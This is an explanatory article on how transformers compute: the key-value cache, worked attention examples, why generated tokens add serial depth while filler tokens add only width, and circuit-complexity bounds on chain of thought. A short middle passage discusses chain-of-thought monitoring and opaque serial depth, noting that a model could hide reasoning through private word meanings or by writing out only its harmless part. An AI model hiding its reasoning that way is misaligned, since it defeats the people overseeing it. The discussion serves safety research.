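# How attention and the key-value cache let extra tokens add sequential computation in transformers, and the limits of that account

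## How a transformer produces a token and what the key-value cache stores

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary) and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses some version of it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through all of them once, whether the next token is the second half of a stock phrase or the answer to a long sum.

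Yet the same model solves longer problems when it writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The usual explanation is that more tokens mean more computation, because each new token attends to everything before it and adds keys and values, vectors that later tokens can use, to the key-value cache. Extra tokens do always add storage and work that can run in parallel. But in a standard transformer, only a generated token, one that the model has produced and then received back as input, adds to the steps that must happen one after another. To separate these effects, we need to know exactly what passes from one token to the next.

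### One token through the layers

Suppose the token at position 5 in a prompt is "cat". The model first looks up "cat" in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba whose parameters anyone can download, that vector has 1,024 numbers. The vector is the same at every position, so the network needs another signal for token order. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. Most current models instead rotate certain vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on the position.

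The vector then goes through the layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-0.6B. Each layer has an attention block, which is the only place where information moves between positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received. Leaving out some rescaling, *POP* (2026) writes layer $l$ as

$$y_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l, K_l^{\text{past}}, V_l^{\text{past}}), \qquad x_{l+1} = y_l + \mathrm{FFN}(y_l)$$

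where $x_l$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $K_l^{\text{past}}$ and $V_l^{\text{past}}$ are the keys and values of earlier tokens. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it wider (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero or applies some similar function, and multiplies the result back down. The vector that the model holds for one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state.

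One run through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of it the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by one more matrix, which gives a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens. Software then either draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding, also called temperature 0). It appends that token to the sequence, and the longer sequence is the input for the next forward pass. The sequence contains only the chosen token, so it doesn't show whether another token was almost as likely.

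### Attention, with numbers

Inside the attention block, the model multiplies each position's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats keys as addresses and values as contents. A position's query picks out the addresses that match it, and the block returns a weighted average of the contents at those addresses. With one row per position in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

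$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and large scores make softmax's gradients very small, which slows training, so Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$. $M$ is the causal mask, whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is 0 if $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ otherwise. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, later positions get no weight.

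In a small example with three positions and vectors of length two, the keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the values are $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(5,5)$. The third position has the query $(2,1)$. Its dot products with the three keys are 2, 1 and 3, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41, 0.71 and 2.12. The exponentials are 4.11, 2.03 and 8.34, which sum to 14.48, so the attention weights are 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576. The output is the weighted sum of the three values, $(5.72, 4.28)$.

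The second position's query is $(0,2)$. Its dot products with the first two keys are 0 and 2. Its dot product with the third key is also 2, but the mask replaces that score with $-\infty$. The first position can attend only to itself.

| Position | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.804 | 0 | (1.96, 8.04) |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.140 | 0.576 | (5.72, 4.28) |

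Without the mask, the second position would put a weight of 0.446 on the third, and its output would move from $(1.96, 8.04)$ to $(3.31, 6.69)$. Adding a third token would change a result that the model had already computed for the second, and the change would spread to every layer above. With the mask, the first two rows of the table are the same whether or not a third token exists. The next layer computes its keys and values for positions 1 and 2 from those unchanged rows, so they don't change either, and the same goes for each layer after that. The model can cache keys and values because they stay valid however much text follows.

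A real layer runs many of these attention operations in parallel. Each one is called a "head" and has its own matrices, and the original transformer had eight per layer. Most current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to make the cache smaller.

### Processing a prompt and generating a reply

The cache stores one key and one value for each position, layer and key-value head. It doesn't store old queries, because the model uses a query only while computing that query's own position. *KVBoost* (2026) notes that when a model encodes position by rotation, the cached keys already have the rotation applied.

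Inference on a new prompt has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass. It computes layer 1 for all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. The model doesn't have to finish position 499 before starting position 500, because attention at each layer needs only the outputs of the layer below. Vaswani and colleagues gave this parallelism as a main reason for the design. Earlier recurrent networks needed $n$ dependent operations to process a sequence of $n$ tokens, while a self-attention layer connects all positions in a constant number. The total work of prefill still grows with the square of the prompt's length, as *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains, but a graphics processor can do most of it in parallel.

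During generation, or decoding, the model produces one token at a time. It cannot start on the next position until the current pass has produced the token that goes there. This dependence is how generated tokens add serial depth. Each pass computes only the new position. It compares the new query with all the cached keys, uses the cached values to compute the attention output, and adds the new key and value to the cache.

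The cache greatly reduces the number of positions the model has to process. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, the prefill pass processes 1,000 positions and produces the first token of the reply. The other 199 passes process one position each, for a total of 1,199. Without a cache, every pass would process the whole sequence so far, for a total of 219,900.

### Deleting the cache

The keys and values depend only on the text and the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed after training. Anyone with the text and the weights can therefore rebuild a deleted cache by running the text through the model again, which produces the same keys and values and the same next-token probabilities.

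Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding with an ordinary cache, then again with no cache, feeding in the full sequence at every step. All 30 tokens matched on all six models, and the version without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This is a short test on small models, but the result follows from the equations, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements them correctly.

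It matters that the recomputation follows the model's own operations. Gemma 3-4B, one of the six models, uses sliding-window attention in 29 of its 34 layers, where each position attends only to a stretch of recent tokens. Rerunning the whole model reproduced its output, but a shortcut that rebuilt the keys and values layer by layer did not. With the shortcut, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice sentence-completion test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Qasim and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut bypassing the window's mask and position handling.

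Deleting cache entries without recomputing them changes the output. The same paper tested five published methods that save memory by permanently discarding part of the cache. On two small Qwen2.5 models, with room for 384 of 512 tokens, only 6% to 28% of the generated tokens matched the full-cache output. That figure probably overstates the damage, since one different token early on can change all the text after it, but the model clearly uses what the cache holds.

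Cached and uncached runs are equivalent apart from rounding, but rounding can change the text a model produces. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026), which seems to deny the equivalence outright, tested three models on grade-school math problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with the cache on and off, and found that the text differed in all 31,500 pairs. The two kinds of run add up the same terms in different orders, and the order affects the result because computers round after each addition. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

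The useful part of the paper is its control, which used 32-bit numbers. On 600 examples per model, the cached and uncached runs produced the same tokens, and the divergence between their probabilities (a measure that is zero when they are identical) was around $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The headline figures are less trustworthy, because they include an average divergence above 10, which is far too large for rounding alone to explain. Most likely, the two runs had already picked different tokens and were continuing different texts. The models also solved only about 1% to 7% of the problems under a tight length limit, so the reported accuracy gap between cached and uncached runs is hard to interpret.

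*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, gives a cleaner demonstration. The company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The order in which numbers were added depended on how many other requests the server was handling, and it can also depend on how much of a sequence is already in the cache. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

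So rounding can change which token is chosen when the top candidates have nearly equal scores, and the texts diverge from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially marked in models that write long chains of thought. This makes results harder to reproduce, but it is not evidence that the cache holds a hidden memory of its own.

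### How big the cache is, and how small a token is

For a model with $L$ layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads and a head dimension of $d_{head}$, with $b$ bytes per number, each token adds

$$2 \cdot L \cdot n_{kv} \cdot d_{head} \cdot b \ \text{bytes}$$

to the cache. The 2 is there because each head stores a key and a value. Qasim and colleagues list Qwen3-0.6B with 28 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. That makes 57,344 numbers, or 114,688 bytes (112 KB), for every token.

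Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, since $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which trains small models with the Qwen3 design, gives a vocabulary of 151,670, or 17.2 bits per token. The cache entry has 917,504 bits, roughly 53,000 times as many. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes up about 22 KB as a list of token numbers, while its cache takes up more than a gigabyte.

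The gap is wider in bigger models. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), and *Reviser* (2026) gives 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 for a model whose other dimensions match Qwen2.5-32B's. With these figures and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 256 KB per token. Other designs store less. A sliding-window layer needs entries only for the tokens inside its window, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which some layers use linear attention, which keeps no key-value cache. Some newer models share or loop cached values, which also changes the calculation.

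The 917,504 bits store a computed result and add no information that the text lacks. The cache is useful because it saves recomputing that result, just as having 8,633 written down saves multiplying 89 by 97, even though the two factors already determine the product.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of written reasoning on this point. It describes generation as one function $\mathcal{M}$ applied repeatedly to a growing text, $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $\oplus$ appends the new token. (Where sampling is random, the paper counts the random seed as part of the input.) In this account, only the text persists from one step to the next, and the cache avoids repeating work. The paper compares the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset.

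The formal claim is correct, but the whiteboard comparison can mislead. A person loses any mental arithmetic they didn't write on the board and may not have time to redo it, while a transformer can still use its intermediate results even if they never appeared in the text. In Qwen3-0.6B, a new position can attend to all 57,344 numbers for each earlier token, whether the software recomputes them or fetches them from the cache. Each step therefore has access to much more than 17 bits of earlier work. These results are available in the layers where the model first produced them, and only the generated token goes back in at the first layer.

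## Why generated tokens add depth and filler tokens add only width

A transformer can reuse results it computed for earlier tokens, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. We can count how many dependent steps this allows by placing every hidden state on a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

### Paths through the grid

$h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $h_t^{0}$ is the token's embedding. Layer $l$ computes its keys and values from the outputs of layer $l-1$, and the causal mask hides later positions, so $h_t^{l}$ depends directly only on $h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_t^{l-1}$. If we draw an arrow from each of those states to $h_t^{l}$, every arrow goes up exactly one layer, either at the same position or to a later one. For example, a path can start at the fifth token of a prompt, go up two layers, and then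 jump to position 300, but that jump takes it up a third layer before it can continue upward from there.

Let $d_t^{l}$ be the length, in layers, of the longest path that ends at $h_t^{l}$. For text that is fixed in advance, $d_t^{0}=0$ at every position, and

$$d_t^{l} = 1 + \max_{s \le t} d_s^{l-1} = l$$

Serial depth does not depend on the position $t$, so a prompt of 10 tokens and one of 100,000 tokens both have a serial depth of $L$, the number of layers in the model.

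Attention never reads $h_t^{L}$, the state in the top row of the grid, because layer $L$ at later positions uses keys and values made from the output of layer $L-1$. The model uses $h_t^{L}$ only to compute the probabilities for the next token. But when the software picks a token from those probabilities and appends it, the new token depends on everything that went into $h_t^{L}$. Its column therefore starts at depth $L$ instead of 0 and reaches $2L$ at the top. If the model generates $N$ tokens and the last one is the answer, the longest path to the answer runs through $NL$ layers. If all the tokens before the answer are filler, meaning that their content doesn't depend on the model's computation, the longest path is still $L$. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, 199 tokens of reasoning and an answer allow paths of 5,600 layers, while 199 dots and an answer allow 28.

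*LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a forum post on experiments at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes filler tokens as extra columns that make the circuit larger but leave its depth capped at the number of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on the same limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They point out that the chain of thought is the only way information can get from later layers back to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long serial computation must therefore leave some intermediate result in the text, where a person or another AI system can look for signs of misbehavior.

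The part about information flow follows from the grid. Their other claim is that humans can by default understand the reasoning a model writes out. This claim is empirical and rests on the fact that these models first learn to imitate human text. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could use words with private meanings, or write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. They give no figure for how long "sufficiently long" is.

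### Dots from the model and dots from the user

A model that prints 100 dots one at a time runs 100 forward passes in sequence, but these passes add no sequential depth if each next token will be a dot whatever the model computes. In that case, the final layer's output doesn't affect the next token, and a dot's embedding is the same vector whether the model generated it or the user typed it. If the user had typed all 100 dots in advance, the model could have processed the question and the dots in one prefill pass and produced the same hidden states, up to rounding.

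A model can also process a finished chain of thought in a single prefill pass, because the text and the weights determine every hidden state. The reasoning still has sequential depth, because the model needed sequential passes to work out which tokens to write. Filler tokens such as dots don't require those passes, because they can be chosen without seeing the question.

Some cases fall between generated and filler tokens. If the model decides when to stop printing dots, the number of dots depends on its computation and can carry a result, just as a word can. Ordinary prose also has stretches that are close to filler. After "as a matter of", the word "fact" is nearly certain whatever the problem is, so it gives later passes very little information about the problem. Real chains of thought therefore presumably stay well below the maximum depth of $NL$.

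A reader of *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* asked why the model should generate the filler when one could paste it into the prompt. The author replied that generated filler looks more like a chain of thought, and that a model may treat text in its own turn differently from text in the user's. Generating the filler could therefore change what a trained model does with it, but it adds no path to the grid. The filler's placement does matter, because dots that come before the question can't attend to it and so are useless for solving it.

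### Twelve steps in three layers

Suppose a task has 12 steps, each step needs the result of the previous one, and there is no shortcut. A three-layer model can do one step per layer. Let $r_k$ be the result of step $k$.

If the model answers directly, the last position of the prompt computes $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and then has no layers left for the remaining nine steps, so the model has to guess.

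If 100 filler tokens follow the question, then at the first of them layer 1 can compute $r_1$ from the prompt, layer 2 can compute $r_2$, and layer 3 can compute $r_3$. Computing $r_4$ would take a fourth layer, which the model doesn't have. The same limit applies at every later filler token, so the model may end up with 101 copies of $r_3$ but still no $r_4$.

With generated tokens that each carry a result, the computation goes like this:

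| Pass | New input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Token produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the prompt | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_3$ |
| 2 | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ | $r_6$ | $r_6$ |
| 3 | $r_6$ | $r_7$ | $r_8$ | $r_9$ | $r_9$ |
| 4 | $r_9$ | $r_{10}$ | $r_{11}$ | $r_{12}$ | $r_{12}$ |

The fourth token is the answer. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024) estimates that a task of depth $D$ needs about $D/L$ extra tokens on a model with $L$ layers, which here is $12/3=4$. According to the paper, adding $m$ filler tokens in parallel to an input of $n$ tokens gives $O(n+m)$ parallel operations, while generating $m$ tokens one at a time also gives $O(mL)$ sequential operations.

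The table assumes that each result fits into one token. If every result is a two-digit number and the model writes one digit per token, the pass that writes the second digit makes no progress along the chain. It can take $r_2$ from an earlier column, recompute $r_3$ in its third layer and write its second digit, but it can't start on $r_4$. The chain then needs eight tokens, although the longest path through eight tokens has 24 layers.

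### Does each token continue where the last one stopped?

People often describe generation as if each new token's computation started where the last one's ended. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog gave a version of this description, writing that the model stores some values from each forward pass and uses them in later ones, which "apparently allows for rudimentary serial thinking".

The comment is right that the cache stores intermediate results. But a new token starts at layer 1, and it can use a stored result no earlier than the layer above the one that produced it. In the 12-step task, a new filler position can get $r_2$ from the cache only in its third layer, and by then its own layers could have computed $r_2$. Having $r_3$ would help, but $r_3$ never enters the cache and can reach layer 1 only if the model generates it as a token.

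*CoTFormer* (Mohtashami, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) compares a chain of $n$ thought tokens to a transformer $n$ times as deep that reuses the same weights, and describes the last input token as "pushed" through the model several times. This estimate of depth agrees with the path count, but the description is misleading for an ordinary language model, which feeds only the generated token back in as input, not the top layer's output vector. It is accurate for the CoTFormer architecture that the paper introduces, where the output vector of one round is the input of the next. Mohtashami and colleagues were interested in another difference, which is that a chain of thought lets attention use the states from earlier rounds, while simply rerunning the same layers does not.

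Cheng and Van Durme also feed vectors back instead of words. They found that a hidden state from about the middle of the network (layer 15 of Llama 2 7B) worked best as the next input. Each pass then adds only about half the model's layers to the path, so they replace $D/L$ with $D/l$, where $l$ is the layer that supplies the vector.

Cheng and Van Durme's experiment is a rough test of depth against width. They fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems. Without intermediate tokens, it solved 8.9% of the test problems. With pause tokens (filler tokens that the model learns to use in training) at a tenth of the length of a written solution, it solved 9.9%. Fed-back vectors at the same ratio raised this to 17.9%, and full written reasoning to 31.5%. Cheng and Van Durme suspect that these problems need sequential work more than parallel work. The results fit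 that explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate depth, because they trained the fed-back vectors to imitate hidden states from worked solutions, while the model with pause tokens learned from questions and answers alone.

### What width can do

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Solving many easy puzzles can take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle. Filler tokens work like extra processors, which speed up the easy puzzles, where many blanks can be filled in independently, but don't help with a hard puzzle in which each blank depends on the others.

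Filler tokens should help when a problem breaks up into many independent checks. For example, finding whether any three numbers in a list of 14 sum to zero involves checking 364 possible triplets, and no check needs the result of another. If the model has six attention heads and each can check one triplet per layer, one position can check six triplets in a layer, and 61 positions can check all 364 in that same layer. The next layer can then collect any match.

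The figures of 364 triplets and six heads come from the LessWrong post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, which describes an experiment from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). Pfau and colleagues found that transformers could use dots to solve two algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. The dots all have the same embedding, so the model has to use the position signal to give each one a different part of the work. The post compares using filler to making the existing layers bigger, and using a chain of thought to adding layers.

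Width can sometimes stand in for depth, because a problem that one method solves in many sequential steps may also have a much shallower solution. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division, where each division needs the previous remainder. For 377 and 233 it takes 12 divisions, which seems like too many sequential steps for a three-layer model to do in one pass. But the model could instead test every candidate from 1 to 233 in parallel, each at its own filler position, and pick the largest that divides both numbers. If testing a candidate takes one or two layers, three layers are enough.

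The number of positions needed to replace sequential steps with parallel work grows quickly. For a pair of ten-digit numbers, Euclid's algorithm never needs more than 50 divisions, while testing every candidate would take billions of positions. So whether a problem is "serial" depends on how much parallel work is available. Liu and colleagues also caution that a problem can be serial in its general form and still have a parallel method that solves most practical cases or gives a good enough approximation.

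A comment under *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* suggests that filler might help even with serial tasks, because parallel work could get each step done in fewer layers. If a 30-layer model normally needs three layers per step, but only two when it can spread the work over filler positions, it can get through 15 steps in one pass instead of 10, without exceeding its 30 layers. So an accuracy gain from filler on multi-step problems doesn't by itself refute the path count. Refuting it would require a task that has no solution shallow enough to fit into the model's layers.

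### Counting elementary steps

So far we have counted each layer as one step, which is crude. It isn't obvious whether normalization should count as a separate layer, or whether attention over 100,000 tokens should count as a single step. Attention adds up contributions from every position, and adding $T$ numbers two at a time takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so in a stricter count longer text adds a little depth.

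Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count this way. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, break the network down into a circuit, a graph of simple operations with no loops. Each gate either combines two numbers (by adding, multiplying, or taking the larger or smaller of them) or applies a piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters is the smallest one:

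$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size poly}(S)} \ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

The size limit rules out a lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input. Such a table could be much shallower than the computation it replaces.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one point that a human could interpret and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat text tokens as interpretable, so in a standard transformer every opaque path fits inside one forward pass, however long the chain of thought gets. (Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a variant with the same property.) The result depends heavily on which points one judges to be interpretable. If the model's written reasoning became unreadable, the same architecture would have a far greater opaque depth.

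One example, worked by hand, uses a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which makes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1), adds up four numbers in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds up four numbers (2), which makes 3.

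The total is 9, for a network that most people would say has two or three layers.

Each layer of a transformer computes sums over vectors with $D$ entries, where $D$ is now the size of a hidden state, and attention also sums over $T$ tokens. Each layer therefore has a depth of $O(\log T + \log D)$, and a model with $L$ layers has a depth of $O(L(\log T + \log D))$. Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with the number of tokens and the size of the hidden state.

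Brown-Cohen and colleagues then calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, which they take as about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others:

| Model | Layers | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
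| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The 8 in the first formula comes from the attention layers. Four of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B attend to the whole text, while the other 22 use a window of 512 tokens. Each of these four layers has two sums over all $T$ tokens, one in the softmax and one in the weighted average of the values.

By this formula, adding 31,744 filler tokens to a 1,024-token context raises $\log_2 T$ from 10 to 15 and the bound from 4,450 to 4,490 steps. A single generated token that carries a result allows another full pass of more than 4,400 steps. In this example, filler adds no depth if we count layers, and less than 1% if we count elementary operations.

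### How much of the depth a trained model uses

Most of the 4,490 sequential steps in the bound for one forward pass of Gemma 3 1B are additions inside dot products and normalizations, not steps of reasoning. One layer takes about 170 steps. The figure is also only an upper bound on the depth of the function itself. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured one reasonable circuit, and a shallower one may exist. Their automatic calculator, which misses some simplifications they made by hand, gives 5,728 for the same model. Most importantly, the bound depends only on the architecture, so it would be identical for a model with random weights, which can't reason at all.

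Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much depth trained models use, working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at all positions up to a certain point in the text and measured how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a clear effect, but skipping one in the second half had hardly any, apart from some layers at the very top. The second half still mattered for the token the model was about to produce, so it seems mostly to refine that choice. The model therefore makes little use of the arrows that run up and to the right in the top half of the grid.

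They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. If a model solved a problem step by step across its layers, later steps should show up in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more of the network. But depth of processing didn't rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of linked facts needed to answer a question. In a smaller Llama model doing arithmetic, all the numbers in the problem stayed important until about the middle of the network, with no sign that the model processed the later ones in later layers.

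These results are suggestive, but they don't establish a measured limit. Except where Csordás and colleagues note otherwise, they come from ten GSM8K problems, and failing to find step-by-step composition doesn't prove that a model never does it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), a follow-up, is consistent with these results. It found that larger models used more layers but about the same fraction of the total, on tasks from simple sentence completion to contest math. It also compared Qwen2.5 models with counterparts trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of thought, and found no significant increase in the depth they used. If that holds for newer models too, training a model to reason at length doesn't increase the depth used in each pass, and any serial computation it adds has to go through the tokens the model writes.

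## What complexity theory proves about extra tokens

Counting paths through the grid shows how many dependent steps a transformer can take, but not which problems need that many. Complexity theory answers part of this question by classifying problems according to how the resources they require grow with the input length $n$. For transformers, the most useful resource to track is circuit depth.

### Circuits and classes of problems

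The circuits in this section consist of gates that each take some bits and output one bit. Depth is again the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and size is the number of gates. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits. Theorists usually require polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. They often also require uniformity, meaning a simple program can construct the circuit for any length.

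| Class | What it allows | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and NOT gates | constant | adding two $n$-bit numbers |
| TC0 | the same gates, plus majority gates | constant | deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s (parity) |
| NC1 | AND and OR gates with two inputs, and NOT gates | proportional to $\log n$ | multiplying $n$ permutations of five objects |
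| P | any program that runs in polynomial time | no limit | finding the output of a given circuit |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets TC0 circuits count. They can therefore compute parity, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. But nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even P, although most theorists expect that it is smaller than both.

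### Multiplying permutations

Five cups stand in a row, labeled A to E from left to right. Rotating the first three cups to the left gives BCADE, and then rotating the last three to the left gives BCDEA. Doing the two rotations in the opposite order gives BDAEC. Each rotation is one of the 120 permutations of five objects. The 60 permutations that can be made with an even number of swaps form a group called A5. The word problem of A5 is to take a list of $n$ of these permutations and find their product, the single permutation that has the same effect as applying all of them in order.

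A model with one token for each of the 60 permutations can solve this with a chain of $n$ tokens. Token $t$ is the product of the first $t$ permutations, and the model gets it by multiplying the previous token by the next permutation on the list. Each step is a lookup in a table with 3,600 entries.

A5 can simulate logic because the order of its permutations matters. If it didn't, a TC0 circuit could count how often each permutation appears and work out the product from the counts. Let a permutation $g$ stand for "true" and the permutation that moves nothing stand for "false", and do the same with another permutation $h$ for a second statement. Now consider the product $g\,h\,g^{-1}h^{-1}$. If either statement is false, the other permutation cancels with its inverse and nothing moves. If both are true, the product moves something as long as $gh$ and $hg$ differ, so it acts as an AND gate.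 In A5 we can nest these gates to any depth. Each level multiplies the length by four, so a circuit with $\log_2 n$ levels becomes a product of about $n^2$ permutations. David Barrington used this idea in the 1980s to prove that the word problem of A5 is as hard as any problem in NC1.

However, we can do much of this work in parallel by multiplying the permutations in neighboring pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. For 128 permutations this takes 7 rounds instead of 127 steps, which is why the problem is in NC1. In this literature, "serial" often means only that no constant number of rounds can solve the problem.

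### The bound on one forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input length $n$ grows, that every number in the network has $O(\log n)$ bits, and that the feed-forward blocks need correspondingly little memory. That many bits is enough to record a position in the text, but too few to store a long text in one vector.

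The bound comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. A layer mostly multiplies numbers and sums at most $n$ of them, and a TC0 circuit can do both in constant depth. The circuit can process all positions at once, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup no longer holds once the model can condition on its own earlier output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

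Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this lowers the bound from TC0 to AC0, because the model can no longer count. With eight significant bits, for example, a running sum of ones stops at 256, since 257 needs nine bits. The paper also pointed out that earlier proofs of the TC0 bound round only after computing an exact sum, while hardware rounds after every addition. It extended the proof to hardware-style rounding for fixed-point numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits but left the corresponding floating-point case open.

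### What generated tokens add

In their main theorem, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by generating about $T$ tokens. Their proof uses one token for each gate. For example, a circuit might have the inputs $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, a gate 3 that computes $x_3$ = NOT $x_1$, and a gate 4 that computes $x_2$ AND $x_3$.

1. At position 2, the position signal contains the instructions for the next gate, which are "NOT, input 1". An attention head fetches $x_1=0$, the feed-forward block flips it, and the model outputs 1.
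2. This 1 is now the token at position 3, where the instructions are "AND, inputs 2 and 3". Attention fetches the two 1s, the feed-forward block combines them, and the model outputs 1, which is the answer.

The depth of the circuit doesn't matter, because each result goes back in at the first layer as a new token.

A pass can do more than simulate one gate per token. Li and colleagues show that if the model's vectors can grow polynomially with the input and its numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits, $T$ generated tokens are exactly as powerful as $T+1$ gates, where each gate can be an entire TC0 circuit. This fits the path count from the grid, where each generated token allowed another full pass through the layers.

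In the gate-by-gate construction, the position signal contains the whole circuit, so each input length needs its own version of the model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoid this by simulating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One set of weights then works at every length. The transformer can't overwrite earlier text, so each generated token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the model adds up all the past moves to find the machine's current place on the tape, then looks for the latest token that wrote something there. It uses attention for both, so the earlier positions serve as working memory, while each new token advances the computation by one step.

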